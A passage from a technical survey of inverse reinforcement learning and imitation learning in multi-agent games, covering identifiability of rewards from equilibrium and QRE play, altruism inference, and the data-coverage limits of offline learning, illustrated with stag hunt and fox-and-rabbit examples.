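Under the first alternative, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, so the hare equilibrium disappears and the hunters no longer face a coordination problem. The second resembles Chicken, in that hunting hare together is the worst outcome for both hunters. One hunting stag while the other hunts hare is now an equilibrium, which it is not in the true game.

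The second alternative barely qualifies, because a hunter whose partner goes for the stag gets exactly 2 from either animal. The February 2025 version of the paper requires a strict preference for the recorded action, which would exclude this table. That requirement prevents such mismatched equilibria when each agent has two actions, but not when each has three or more. The definition doesn't limit the payoffs where both agents deviate from their recorded actions, so new equilibria of any kind can appear there.

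In a Markov game, training on a reward that fits the recorded behaviour perfectly can still lead to lasting losses. Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game in which two players first choose between two actions. If their choices match, each player receives 2 or 3 immediately and 1 at every later step. If their choices differ, both receive 0 forever. The recorded players both choose the first action. Under one feasible reward, choosing differently is also an equilibrium, so players trained on that reward may settle on a mismatch. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a mismatched player could gain at least 11 in the true game by switching actions, made up of an immediate 2 and a discounted 9 from later steps. This loss grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

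The paper also translates the definition into conditions on individual actions, and the stag hunt is a useful check on them. According to a lemma in the appendix of the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, a reward is feasible if and only if

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = V_i(s)\ \text{ if } \pi_i(a_i\mid s)>0, \qquad \bar Q_i(s,a_i)\le V_i(s)\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Every action the agent uses must have the same marginalised value, and no unused action may have a higher one. For two hunters who always choose stag, these conditions reduce to the two inequalities above.

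A second lemma gives an explicit formula for the rewards in equilibria without randomisation, but it fails the check. Under this formula, an agent's reward can fall below the equilibrium value only where the other agents act as recorded. In the stag hunt, hunter 1 would have to earn 3 whenever hunter 2 goes for the hare. The true payoffs there are 0 and 1, so the formula excludes the true game from the feasible set. The formula contradicts the example in both versions of the paper. Leaving the reward unrestricted wherever the other agents depart from their recorded behaviour fixes the formula.

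Freihaut and Ramponi consider shrinking the set by requiring every equilibrium of the true game to be an equilibrium of the inferred one. This would help a great deal in the stag hunt. Preserving the hare equilibrium would rule out the first alternative in the table. Preserving the equilibrium in which each hunter chooses stag a quarter of the time would require that matching a partner who hunts stag be worth exactly three times as much as matching one who hunts hare. But a record of one pair rarely contains more than one equilibrium, and Freihaut and Ramponi point out that computing even one equilibrium of a general-sum Markov game is intractable.

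### Working backwards from mistakes

Hunters who make softmax mistakes reveal more about their rewards, because every combination of their choices sometimes occurs. The February 2025 version works backwards from the QRE computed in the previous section, in which hunter 1 chooses stag 78% of the time and hunter 2 89%. The analyst knows their rationality parameters, 0.5 and 1, and knows that the game is symmetric, so one payoff table applies to both hunters.

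Let $x$ be what a hunter gains by choosing stag instead of hare when his partner chooses stag, and $y$ what he gains by choosing hare instead of stag when his partner chooses hare. The true values are 3 and 1. Against a partner who chooses stag with probability $q$, stag is better than hare by $qx-(1-q)y$ on average. The softmax rule turns the two observed frequencies into two linear equations:

$$0.89x-0.11y=\frac{\log(0.78/0.22)}{0.5}\approx 2.53, \qquad 0.78x-0.22y=\frac{\log(0.89/0.11)}{1}\approx 2.09.$$

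Doubling the first and subtracting the second leaves $x\approx 2.97$, and then $y\approx 1.03$. These are the true differences, apart from the rounding of the frequencies. (The February text reports the first difference with the wrong sign, as if a hare were worth 3 more than a shared stag. Its own equations give the opposite.)

We can recover only two differences between the four payoffs from the hunters' behaviour. If every hunter earned 10 more whenever his partner went for the stag, regardless of what he did himself, nobody would behave differently. We therefore can't infer from the record how much a hunter benefits when his partner hunts stag, only how he prefers to respond.

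The solution is also sensitive to small errors in the observed frequencies. If the analyst had counted 88% for hunter 2 instead of 89%, he would have found $x\approx 3.18$ and $y\approx 2.21$, with $y$ more than twice its true value. With 1,000 recorded rounds, chance alone produces errors of about one percentage point. These errors have a large effect because the two hunters behave so similarly. The determinant of the two equations is $p-q$, the difference between their frequencies of choosing stag, which is only −0.11 here.

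When the hunters have the same rationality parameter, the difference vanishes. With both parameters at 1, each hunter chooses stag 94% of the time, and both equations become

$$0.94x-0.06y\approx 2.75.$$

The true values satisfy it, but so do $x=2.8$ and $y=-2$, which make stag the better choice whatever the partner does. So even assuming a QRE, we can't always tell from the hunters' behaviour whether they had a coordination problem.

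With QRE play, the more extreme distortions require payoffs far from zero. A mismatch can be an equilibrium only if $x$ is zero or negative, and the equation then requires a $y$ of −46 or lower. An analyst who knows that payoffs lie between, say, −10 and 10 can rule that out. This agrees with simulations of simple games in which Freihaut and Ramponi inferred rewards from both Nash and QRE play. The rewards inferred from QRE play created no new equilibria in which players always choose the same action, and they correlated better with the true rewards than those inferred from Nash equilibria.

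### A reward averaged over the partner's actions

The symmetry assumption did much of the work in this example. Without it, each hunter has his own $x$ and $y$, and his behaviour supplies a single equation for the two of them. For hunter 1 alone, all of the following payoffs fit:

| $x$ | $y$ | Chooses stag with the recorded partner (89% stag) | Chooses stag with a new partner (50% stag) |
|---|---|---|---|
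| 2 | −6.8 | 78% | 90% |
| 3 | 1 | 78% | 62% |
| 4 | 9.4 | 78% | 21% |

More rounds with the same partner cannot distinguish these candidate reward functions, because they have the same average reward and differ only in how they split it between the partner's two actions.

In general, putting the averaged reward $\bar r_i$ and the averaged transitions $P_i$ into Cao and colleagues' formula for a single softmax agent gives

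$$\bar r_i(s,a_i)=\tfrac{1}{\lambda_i}\log \pi_i(a_i\mid s)+v_i(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a_i)\,v_i(s').$$

The function $v_i$ is free, as it was for one agent. Once the analyst has chosen it, the behaviour determines $\bar r_i$ but not the reward function $r_i$ behind it. Freihaut and Ramponi show that for two players he can choose agent 1's rewards freely for all but one of the partner's actions in each state, and the last one adjusts to make the average come out right. (The last action must be one that the partner takes with positive probability.)

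The gap between the number of unknown payoffs and the number of equations grows quickly with the number of agents. In a game with a single state and two players with two actions each, a player's policy provides one equation for that player's four payoffs. With five players who have five actions each, it provides four equations for 3,125 payoffs.

The average is enough to work out agent $i$'s best response only while its partners keep behaving as they did in the recorded trajectories. But researchers usually train all the agents on inferred rewards so that the agents can change their behaviour together.

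### Two players with opposed interests

In a zero-sum game, both players' behaviour bears on the same payoffs, which improves the count. Let $r(a,b)$ be the payoff to player 1 and the loss to player 2, and suppose that player 1 has $m$ actions and player 2 has $n$. Liao and colleagues write the QRE of a one-shot game, with one rationality parameter $\lambda$ for both players, as

$$\sum_b \pi_2(b)\,[r(a,b)-r(1,b)]=\tfrac1\lambda\log\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_1(1)}, \qquad \sum_a \pi_1(a)\,[r(a,b)-r(a,1)]=-\tfrac1\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(b)}{\pi_2(1)}.$$

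The first equation holds for each of player 1's actions except action 1, which the others are compared with, and the second holds for each of player 2's actions except action 1. This gives $m+n-2$ equations for $mn$ payoffs, so behaviour alone does not determine the payoff table, even when the players' interests are exactly opposed. With three actions each, there are 4 equations for 9 payoffs, and with ten actions each, there are 18 for 100.

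Liao and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns by assuming that the payoffs depend on a few known features. Each pair of actions has a feature vector $\phi(a,b)$ with $d$ entries, and the payoff is the weighted sum $\langle\phi(a,b),\theta\rangle$, so only the $d$ weights in $\theta$ are unknown. Substituting this sum into the equations gives a linear system for $\theta$, and they prove that the weights are unique if and only if its matrix has rank $d$. Uniqueness therefore requires $d \le m+n-2$, but this condition is not sufficient.

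Take a fox that digs up one of two burrows while a rabbit hides in one of them. The fox earns $\theta_1$ if both choose the left burrow, $\theta_2$ if both choose the right one, and nothing if they choose differently. There are two weights and two equations. If the left burrow is worth 2 to the fox and the right one 1, and $\lambda=1$, the fox digs on the left about 52% of the time and the rabbit hides there about 36% of the time. An analyst who sees these frequencies solves

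$$0.36\,\theta_1-0.64\,\theta_2=\log(0.52/0.48)\approx0.08, \qquad 0.52\,\theta_1-0.48\,\theta_2=-\log(0.36/0.64)\approx0.58,$$

and finds about 2.1 and 1.0. The fox's own choices are nearly even and would suggest that it hardly cares which burrow it digs up. It is mostly the rabbit's avoidance of the left burrow that reveals the difference in value.

If both burrows are worth 2, the fox and the rabbit each choose left half the time, and the two equations become the same one, $\theta_1=\theta_2$. They would behave the same way if both burrows were worth 200, or if both were worth −2, in which case the fox wants to avoid the rabbit. The features are the same as before, so an analyst can't tell from the features alone whether the rank condition will hold, and also needs to know how the players behaved.

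When the condition holds, Liao and colleagues first estimate both players' policies from the record, by counting or any other method that converges to the right answer, and then fit the weights $\theta$ to the equations by least squares. Frequencies counted from $N$ independent rounds have errors of order $1/\sqrt N$. The least-squares solution changes smoothly with the frequencies as long as the matrix keeps its rank, so the errors in the weights shrink at the same rate, and quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves them. The errors are larger when the matrix is close to losing rank, as with the two hunters who behaved too much alike.

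When the condition fails, a single estimate would be arbitrary, and Liao and colleagues construct a confidence set meant to capture all feasible weights. For the fox and the rabbit with equal burrows, this set must include the whole line $\theta_1=\theta_2$, up to the analyst's limit on the size of the weights. More rounds narrow the set around this line but don't shorten it. Reporting the set is still more useful than reporting one point in it, because the set shows that the burrows are equally valuable and that the record doesn't determine how valuable.

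Liao and colleagues extend the approach to zero-sum Markov games. They also estimate the transition probabilities, which they need to compute rewards from long-run values.

### New partners and simpler rewards

Outside zero-sum games, a second partner can provide the missing equations. Suppose that hunter 1 also hunts with someone who chooses stag half the time, and that he then chooses stag in 62% of the rounds. If he has the same payoffs with both partners, his behaviour with the new one adds the equation

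$$0.5x-0.5y=\frac{\log(0.62/0.38)}{0.5}\approx0.98.$$

Combining this with the first partner's equation gives $x\approx2.97$ and $y\approx1.01$ without assuming symmetry. This estimate is also much less sensitive to error, because the partners differ by 39 percentage points. An error of one percentage point in any of the four frequencies now changes $y$ by at most about 0.2.

In a Markov game, a new partner can also change which states follow from an agent's actions. This provides the second set of dynamics that Cao and colleagues needed to identify a single agent's reward. Freihaut and Ramponi observe that finding another partner may be easier than finding another environment, and they adapt a single-agent theorem to this case. Agent 1's averaged reward must be the same with both partners, so the formula for $\bar r_i$ gives two expressions for it, one with a free function $v_1$ and the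 other with a free function $v_2$. Setting them equal produces one linear equation for each state-action pair, with $2|S|$ unknowns, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Constants added to $v_1$ and $v_2$ can always cancel, so the rank of the system is at most $2|S|-1$. If the rank equals $2|S|-1$, the averaged reward is known up to an added constant.

Requiring the averaged reward to be the same with both partners is restrictive. The stag hunt fails this condition because the average reward for stag is $3q$, which depends directly on the partner. The condition is more plausible when, for example, a mouse wants food and different partners block different routes to it, because the partner affects where the mouse can go but not what the food is worth.

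Another way to narrow the set is to restrict the form of the reward. Freihaut and Ramponi consider separable rewards, which are the sum of a part that depends on the agent's own action and a part that depends on the other player's:

$$r_1(s,a,b)=f(s,a)+g(s,b).$$

If the analyst observes the same agent and the same partner policy in two environments with different dynamics, the $g$ terms have the same average in both and cancel. Freihaut and Ramponi state that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant, again when the rank is $2|S|-1$. This holds for the averaged reward, and hence for the differences in $f$ between the agent's own actions in each state, but it can't hold for $g$ in general, because any change to $g$ that averages to zero under the partner's policy has no effect in either environment. If the partner's policy differs between the environments, Freihaut and Ramponi give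 a stricter rank condition and fix the value of one partner action at zero.

In a one-shot separable zero-sum game, one QRE is enough to determine the whole payoff table up to a constant, because player 1's choices reveal the differences in $f$ and player 2's choices reveal those in $g$. The February 2025 version derives this result. It agrees with the count above, because a separable table has only $m+n-1$ free numbers, one of which is the constant.

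However, separability removes most of the strategic interaction from the immediate payoffs. A hunter with separable payoffs would gain the same amount by switching from hare to stag whatever his partner did. In the stag hunt, he gains 3 by switching if his partner chooses stag and loses 1 if his partner chooses hare, so no separable reward can represent it. In a Markov game, the agents can still affect each other through the state, so a modeller can represent the interaction there instead. Catching a stag would then be a state that the hunters reach only if both pursue it.

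### Telling altruism from self-interest

A study of altruism combines the two ideas. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each agent has an intrinsic reward $u_i$, which depends on the state and its own action, and an altruism level $\alpha_i$, which is the weight it gives to the intrinsic rewards of the others. In a group of $n$ agents, agent $i$ acts on

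$$r_i(s,a)=u_i(s,a_i)+\frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq i}u_k(s,a_k).$$

An agent with level $\alpha_i=0$ is selfish, one with a positive level wants the others to do well, and one with a negative level wants them to do badly. If every agent has a level of −1, the game is zero-sum. If every agent has a level of $n-1$, they all have the same reward and the game is cooperative. Levels between these two values give general-sum games.

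If we observe only one group, a cook who keeps passing onions to a colleague may enjoy passing onions, or may want the colleague to be able to cook. If the same cook stops when paired with someone who has no interest in cooking, the second explanation becomes much more likely. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version of this. With one group, the intrinsic rewards can be determined only up to shaping, even if the analyst already knows every altruism level. If each agent is observed in two groups that produce sufficiently different dynamics (the rank must again be $2|S|-1$), the altruism levels are determined exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. One additional agent is enough to form these groups. In a two-player game, for example, three agents can form three pairs, with each agent in two of them.

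The proof assumes that the agents play a QRE with a known rationality parameter, that they know each other's intrinsic rewards, and that each is equally altruistic towards everybody. Villin and Dimitrakakis's preferred estimation method does not assume exact QRE play. It first infers a range of plausible policies for each group from the record. It then rates each candidate reward by how far those policies are from the softmax responses that the reward would imply, without solving a game for each candidate. The paper compares this method with a more direct one, which computes a QRE for each candidate and the probability of the record under it. Both methods are Bayesian, so they start from a prior distribution over rewards and return a range of rewards weighted by plausibility.

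The first test used randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. There were four agents, which makes four possible groups, and 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps. Altruism levels ranged from −5 to 5. The errors below are scaled so that random guessing would score 1:

| Method | Error in altruism, four groups | Error in altruism, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first, then rewards | 0.024 | 0.352 |
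| QRE for each candidate reward | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | not tested | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | not tested | 3.313 |

All methods had the same total number of trajectories. MAMQL, which is based on inverse Q-learning, and Yu and colleagues' MA-AIRL were adapted to the altruism model but not to several groups, so they can be compared fairly only in the right-hand column. There they do much worse than the two new methods, even though they were given the true rationality parameter.

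Varied groups help less consistently than the theory might suggest. Variety reduced the error of the preferred method by a factor of about 15, but the method that computes a QRE did nearly as well with one group as with four. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers what can be inferred from behaviour alone, because both methods also use prior assumptions about likely rewards. In a second set of games, with four players drawn from six agents, the QRE method was less robust, and its results got worse with more trajectories. Villin and Dimitrakakis suspect that fitting a QRE becomes harder with more data. In these games, five groups were enough to improve the estimates substantially. Adding more groups had a drawback as well as a benefit, because the same number of trajectories had to be divided among them.

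Villin and Dimitrakakis's other experiment used a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, with 3,420 states. Three chefs worked in pairs. One earned a reward for delivering dishes, another for cooking them, and the third for both. All were slightly antisocial, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the rewards from 1,000 trajectories, they replaced one chef with an artificial partner that acted on the inferred intrinsic rewards, at altruism levels from −8 to 8. This is a demanding test because the recorded chefs never behaved generously, so the partner can do so only if the inference method correctly separated what one chef wants from the other's reluctance to provide it.

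The preferred method passed when the record included all three pairs. Its error in how well the remaining chef fared, compared with a partner that knew the true rewards, was 0.025. The error was 0.330 with one pair, 0.450 with MAMQL, and 0.548 with a partner that copied the recorded behaviour. When the experimenters raised the intended altruism of the MAMQL partner, the remaining chef did no better and in some cases did worse, because the partner gave more weight to something the chef did not want.

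These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated agents followed a QRE, their rewards had exactly the assumed form, and the methods were given the game's dynamics. In a real kitchen, the assumption of a single altruism level may fail first. If a chef helps one colleague and obstructs another, the differences in behaviour between pairs reflect both the chef's feelings about the colleagues and what the colleagues want. A model with one altruism level for both colleagues will attribute some of the difference to the wrong cause.

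## What a fixed dataset leaves unobserved

Villin and Dimitrakakis gave their methods the rules of the kitchen. An analyst who has only a recording must estimate the transition probabilities from the outcomes it contains. The recording provides no evidence about where an untried action leads or how the agents would have behaved in states they never reached.

These gaps affect the inferred reward because inferring a reward from a choice requires comparing that choice with the alternatives, and the value of an alternative depends on what would have followed it.

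### Actions the agent never tried

Suppose a mouse always turns left at a fork and arrives in a meadow. A candidate reward function assigns 0 for turning left, 1 for turning right and 2 for arriving in the meadow. If the right-hand path leads to a swamp worth nothing, turning left earns 2 in total and turning right earns 1, so the candidate explains the mouse's choice. If the right-hand path also leads to the meadow, turning right earns 3, and the candidate wrongly predicts a right turn. More recordings of this mouse won't show where the right-hand path leads, because the mouse never takes it.

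*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies this problem for a single expert who always takes the same action in a given state. Earlier definitions of the feasible reward set required the expert's action to be optimal in every state, even those the expert never enters. Their definition requires only that the expert's policy earn the highest possible expected return from the starting states, so what the expert would do in states it never reaches doesn't matter.

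Even this larger set depends on transitions that the data may not contain, so the authors enclose it between two sets that can be learned. Let $\mathcal P$ contain every transition model that agrees with the true one wherever the data provide evidence, and let $\mathcal R(P')$ be the feasible set under model $P'$. Then

$$\mathcal R^{\cap}=\bigcap_{P'\in\mathcal P}\mathcal R(P'), \qquad \mathcal R^{\cup}=\bigcup_{P'\in\mathcal P}\mathcal R(P').$$

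A reward in $\mathcal R^{\cap}$ explains the behaviour whatever the untried actions do, while a reward in $\mathcal R^{\cup}$ explains it for at least one possibility of what they do. The candidate for the mouse belongs only to $\mathcal R^{\cup}$. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no data of this kind can narrow the two sets further.

With recordings of the expert alone, every reward in $\mathcal R^{\cap}$ gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. This is because an untried action might lead exactly where the expert's action leads, so that only the immediate rewards differ. So no reward that is certain to be feasible can describe a mouse that gives up something now to get something better later. Lazzati and colleagues observe that this makes IRL much like behavioural cloning, with the same limitations. The remedy is a second dataset in which some agent,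 not necessarily an expert, tries other actions. If another mouse turns right and ends up in the swamp, the analyst's candidate reward moves into $\mathcal R^{\cap}$.

Lazzati and colleagues propose two algorithms for this pair of datasets. IRLO estimates the expert's policy from one and the transitions from the other, then computes both sets as if the estimates were exact. PIRLO allows for sampling error by putting a confidence region around the estimated transitions. It accepts a reward as feasible only if the expert's action is the best even under the least favourable model in the region, and rejects it only if the action is not the best even under the most favourable one. All other rewards remain undecided. An analyst can therefore use PIRLO to check a reward from another method. Lazzati and colleagues tried this with highway driving data and a few interpretable rewards.

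The expert dataset must be large enough to include every state the expert visits. For a state that occurs in 1% of episodes, about 300 episodes give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The second dataset must grow with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error in the sets. PIRLO's guarantee adds a term that grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that term by 64.

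Later work relaxes the sharp division between feasible and infeasible rewards. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) grades a candidate reward by how close the expert comes to the best possible return under that reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the feasible-set approach to suboptimal demonstrators.

### A cautious model of the world

Many applications need a single reward function and a policy trained on it. An optimiser that trains in an estimated model tends to exploit the model's errors. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, discourage this with a penalty. Their single-agent method, Offline ML-IRL, which dates from 2023, first fits a transition model $\hat P$ to all the available data, including any from agents other than the expert. It then searches for the reward parameters $\theta$ that make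 the expert's recorded actions most likely:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb E_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the best softmax policy in the estimated model when the reward is $r_\theta(s,a)+U(s,a)$. The penalty $U$ grows with the model's uncertainty about a state and action. Zeng and colleagues measure this uncertainty by fitting several models and comparing them. The algorithm alternates between a small change to the reward and a small improvement to the policy, and it runs all rollouts inside the estimated model. On simulated robot-control tasks, the method did better than earlier offline IRL and imitation methods, especially with few demonstrations.

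Zeng and colleagues prove that the transition model needs to be accurate only for the states and actions the expert visits. This is consistent with the example of the mouse at the fork, because an expert who fits their softmax model takes every action some of the time, so the visited actions include all the alternatives. They guarantee that the inferred reward explains the demonstrations almost as well as any candidate could, given the estimated model and the penalty, but not that it is close to the true reward.

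The penalty can distort the inferred reward. In the example where the agent went left 80 times out of 100 and its journey then ended, the reward for left had to be 1.39 higher than for right. If the model's predictions are less certain for the right-hand path, which appears less often in the data, the penalty might subtract 0.5 there. The best-fitting difference in reward would then be only 0.89, because the penalty already accounts for part of the agent's reluctance to go right. More data removes this distortion only if it also removes the penalty.

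### Joint actions and deviations

The gaps are much larger with several agents. Five agents with six actions each have $6^5=7{,}776$ joint actions in every state. A dataset with 1,000 visits to a state can contain at most 13% of that state's joint actions, and usually contains far fewer because the agents repeat themselves.

Fu and colleagues average over the other agents' recorded policies, which avoids much of this problem because the five agents together then require only 30 estimates per state. But the analyst still needs the joint transitions to find out how a changed team would perform.

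The states that the agents never reached also matter again. Lazzati and colleagues could ignore them because a single agent that follows the expert stays on the expert's path, but in a game another agent can force it off that path.

In a variant of the fox and rabbit game, the rabbit can also choose a thicket, where the fox can't reach it and both get 0. If it chooses a burrow instead, the fox gains 10 for catching it in the left one or 1 for catching it in the right one, and loses 2 for digging up an empty burrow. The rabbit's payoffs are the negatives of the fox's. A fox that plays well digs on the left 20% of the time and earns 0.4 on average whichever burrow the rabbit chooses. The rabbit therefore does best to stay in the thicket, and that is all it does in a recording of equilibrium play.

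A clone of this pair matches the recording perfectly. But the cloned fox has no data about the burrows, and standard count-based cloning chooses at random in a state it has never seen. The fox therefore digs on each side half the time, and if the rabbit discovers this, it can hide on the right and gain 0.5 on average.

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) introduced the distinction between a value gap and a regret gap to describe this situation. The value gap is the difference between the experts' returns and the learned policies' returns when all agents follow them, and it is 0 for the fox and the rabbit. The regret gap is how much an agent could gain by deviating from the learned policies minus how much it could gain by deviating from the experts' policies, which is 0.5 here. When the experts play a Nash equilibrium, the regret gap equals the Nash gap of the learned policies.

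Recording more equilibrium play doesn't help. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any method that learns from a fixed dataset, there is a two-player zero-sum game in which the method's Nash gap stays large, even with unlimited data and known transitions. This includes methods that first infer a reward and then train policies on it. Only an assumption that connects the burrows to something in the record could help, for example that catching a rabbit is worth the same everywhere.

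### Measuring what a deviation would need

The all-policy deviation concentrability coefficient measures how badly a dataset covers the states that deviations could lead to. With two agents, it is

$$\mathcal C_{\max}=\max_{i}\ \max_{\pi_{-i}}\ \max_{\pi_i^\star\in \mathrm{br}(\pi_{-i})}\ \max_{t,s}\ \frac{d_t^{\,\pi_i^\star,\,\pi_{-i}^E}(s)}{\rho_t(s)}.$$

The set $\mathrm{br}(\pi_{-i})$ contains agent $i$'s best responses to $\pi_{-i}$, which can be any policy of the other agent. The numerator is the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$ when agent $i$ plays one of these best responses against the other agent's expert policy $\pi_{-i}^E$. The denominator is the frequency of that state in the dataset. If a deviating agent would always reach a state that appears in one episode out of 50, the ratio is 50. If the state never appears in the dataset, the ratio is infinite.

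The coefficient considers responses to every possible policy, not only the experts', because an agent may face a learned policy that differs from the expert's. The rabbit's best response to the expert fox is to stay in the thicket, so the coefficient would be 1 if it considered only responses to the experts. But the rabbit will face the cloned fox, and its best response to that fox leads to the burrows. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-state game with the same structure. In this game, deviations that would be sensible against the experts stay within the recorded states, but $\mathcal C_{\max}$ is infinite. The paper proves that every method limited to a fixed dataset has an expected Nash gap of at least $(H-1)/60$ in some game of this kind, where $H$ is the number of steps.

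If $\mathcal C_{\max}$ is finite, reaching a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$ takes at least on the order of $\mathcal C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case. For a game with $S$ states and at most $A$ actions per player, cloning needs at most about $H^4SA\,\mathcal C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. Both bounds scale as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so a more elaborate method can't improve on cloning's dependence on $\varepsilon$. If the states that a deviation would reach appear half as often in the data, the lower bound doubles and the upper bound quadruples.

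These formulas are more useful for showing which factors matter than for deciding how much data to record. For a game with 72 states, four actions per player, rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound in *Learning Equilibria from Data* requires about 47 billion trajectories to guarantee a Nash gap of 1 with 95% confidence, even with the best possible coverage. Cloning may do well with far fewer, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

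Asking the experts what they would do in new states avoids the dependence on $\mathcal C_{\max}$. The 2025 algorithms that do this query the experts while exploring the game, so they can't be used with only a fixed dataset.

### Carrying knowledge to states that were never recorded

The lower bounds treat every state as unrelated to every other. In practice, a fox that knows how to dig at one burrow knows something about digging at a similar one. Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, work out when such similarities can replace direct coverage. They consider linear Markov games, in which each agent's transitions and rewards, averaged over the other agents' expert policies, are linear functions of known features $\varphi(s,a_i)$. What matters in such a game is whether the data cover the features that a deviation would produce.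 The new coefficient is the largest value of

$$\sqrt{\bar\varphi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\bar\varphi},$$

where $\bar\varphi$ is the average feature vector at a given step for an agent that deviates, and $\Lambda$ is the average of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ over the recorded data at that step. The coefficient is large when a deviation produces combinations of features that are rare in the data. For example, if a deviation always produces a feature that is otherwise independent of the rest and appears in 1% of the data, the value is 10. Viano and colleagues prove that the number of trajectories sufficient for cloning grows with the square of this coefficient and with the number of features, but not with the number of states.

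The features must still describe the game. Using the same feature for every state and action would give the coefficient its lowest possible value, 1, but the policy couldn't distinguish between states. The model could fit any tabular game if each state and action had its own feature, but nothing learned in one state would then apply to another.

Viano and colleagues test three sets of features in a game with 72 states and four actions, where two players race to a corner of a three-by-three grid and the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. They cloned an equilibrium using 288 separate features, 80 features that describe how the players' positions relate, and 262 features from a linear neural network. Cloning with the first two sets fitted the training data perfectly but did not reduce the Nash gap, which fell to zero only with the network's features. So neither a good fit to the recorded behaviour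 nor a small number of features indicates that the features carry over to the right states. Viano and colleagues suggest estimating the coefficient to find out whether cloning is safe, but leave this for future work.

Viano and colleagues' experiment with the board game Connect4 shows how large the problem can be. The first player can always win with perfect play, and the expert was a perfect solver. A neural network that cloned the solver's games as first player won none of its games against an opponent trained to exploit it and 54% against the weakest of the six opponents. A version that could query the solver in new positions won 21% and 97% respectively. The solver's games contain few examples of how to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

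### Sample bounds that assume free experiments

These results concern policies. For rewards, the February 2025 version of Freihaut and Ramponi offers bounds on how many samples are enough to recover the feasible reward set. Its standard of accuracy is also the Nash gap, computed for the policies that the recovered rewards produce. When the agents play a Nash equilibrium without randomising, the number of samples is of order

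$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\prod_{i}|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The product over agents is the number of joint actions, so it contributes a factor of 7,776 for the team of five. For two players in a QRE, the bound is

$$\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S||A_1||A_2|}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2\,\Delta_{\min}^4},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that either player gives to any action.

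If a player takes some action only 5% of the time, the last factor is $1/0.05^4=160{,}000$. This factor arises because the method infers individual payoffs from averages. When a partner's action has a probability of 0.05, its payoff has a weight of only 1/20 in the average, so an error of 0.01 in the average can become an error of 0.2 in that payoff. The estimated probability of the action adds another error. In Freihaut and Ramponi's analysis, the two together multiply errors by up to $1/0.05^2=400$, and reducing errors by a factor of 400 takes $400^2$ times as many samples. At a probability of 0.01, the last factor is 100 million. With six actions per player, it is at least 1,296, because at least one action must have a probability of 1/6 or less. The mistakes that make QRE play more informative than Nash play therefore help much less when they are rare.

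Both bounds also assume a generative model, meaning that the analyst can pick any state and joint action and observe what follows as often as necessary, and they assume that the analyst samples every such pair equally often. In a recorded dataset, the agents' choices determine which pairs appear. If two players each independently take a rare action 5% of the time in some state, they take them together in one visit out of 400, so collecting 100 examples takes about 40,000 visits to that state. Five such players take their rare actions together in one visit out of 3.2 million. The bounds don't cover data collected this way, and no finite bound exists for a combination that never occurs.

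### Training on inferred labels

An analyst can label a large log of mixed behaviour with an inferred reward and then run offline multi-agent reinforcement learning on it. The log provides evidence about transitions, but it also contains joint actions that the experts avoided, and the inferred reward is least reliable for those actions.

Suppose that two expert hunters always chose stag, and the log also includes rounds in which one hunter chose stag and the other chose hare. For these rounds, the second alternative in the earlier table of feasible payoffs assigns 2 to the hunter who chose hare and −1 to his partner, although both actually got nothing. The mismatch is an equilibrium under those payoffs, so a learning algorithm could settle on it even if the algorithm works correctly.

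Errors in the labels add to errors in the transitions. A lemma in Freihaut and Ramponi's February version bounds the Nash gap by two sums of errors, one over the states that the trained agents visit and the other over the states that a deviating agent would visit. Take rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$. If every label is off by at most 0.1, the labels contribute at most $2\times0.1/(1-0.9)=2$ to the gap. If every transition distribution is off by 0.01 in total variation distance, the transitions contribute up to another 1.8. These modest errors therefore allow a gap of 3.8, when the highest possible return is 10. The calculation assumes that training finds an exact equilibrium for the inferred rewards and that the errors are just as small in states the log doesn't contain. Freihaut and colleagues point out that offline learning in zero-sum games needs similar coverage of deviations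 even when the rewards are recorded.

Offline reinforcement learning usually uses pessimism as a safeguard, lowering the estimated value of actions with little support in the data. This can correct for a bad reward label. Suppose both hunters hunt stag in most logged rounds, and the algorithm subtracts 1 from the payoff of every other joint action. A hunter who chooses hare while the other chooses stag then gets 1 instead of 2. He would get 2 by switching to stag, so the mismatch is no longer an equilibrium, and the hunters go back to hunting stag together.

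The same protection can hide bad labels. If every label in the log were 0, the penalty alone would make a shared stag the best outcome for both hunters. A team may therefore perform well after pessimistic training because of the log rather than the inferred reward. An analyst can check this by training again with constant or shuffled labels. If the new team does equally well, good performance is not evidence that the inferred reward is right.

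## Adversarial training and inverse Q-learning for agents with separate rewards

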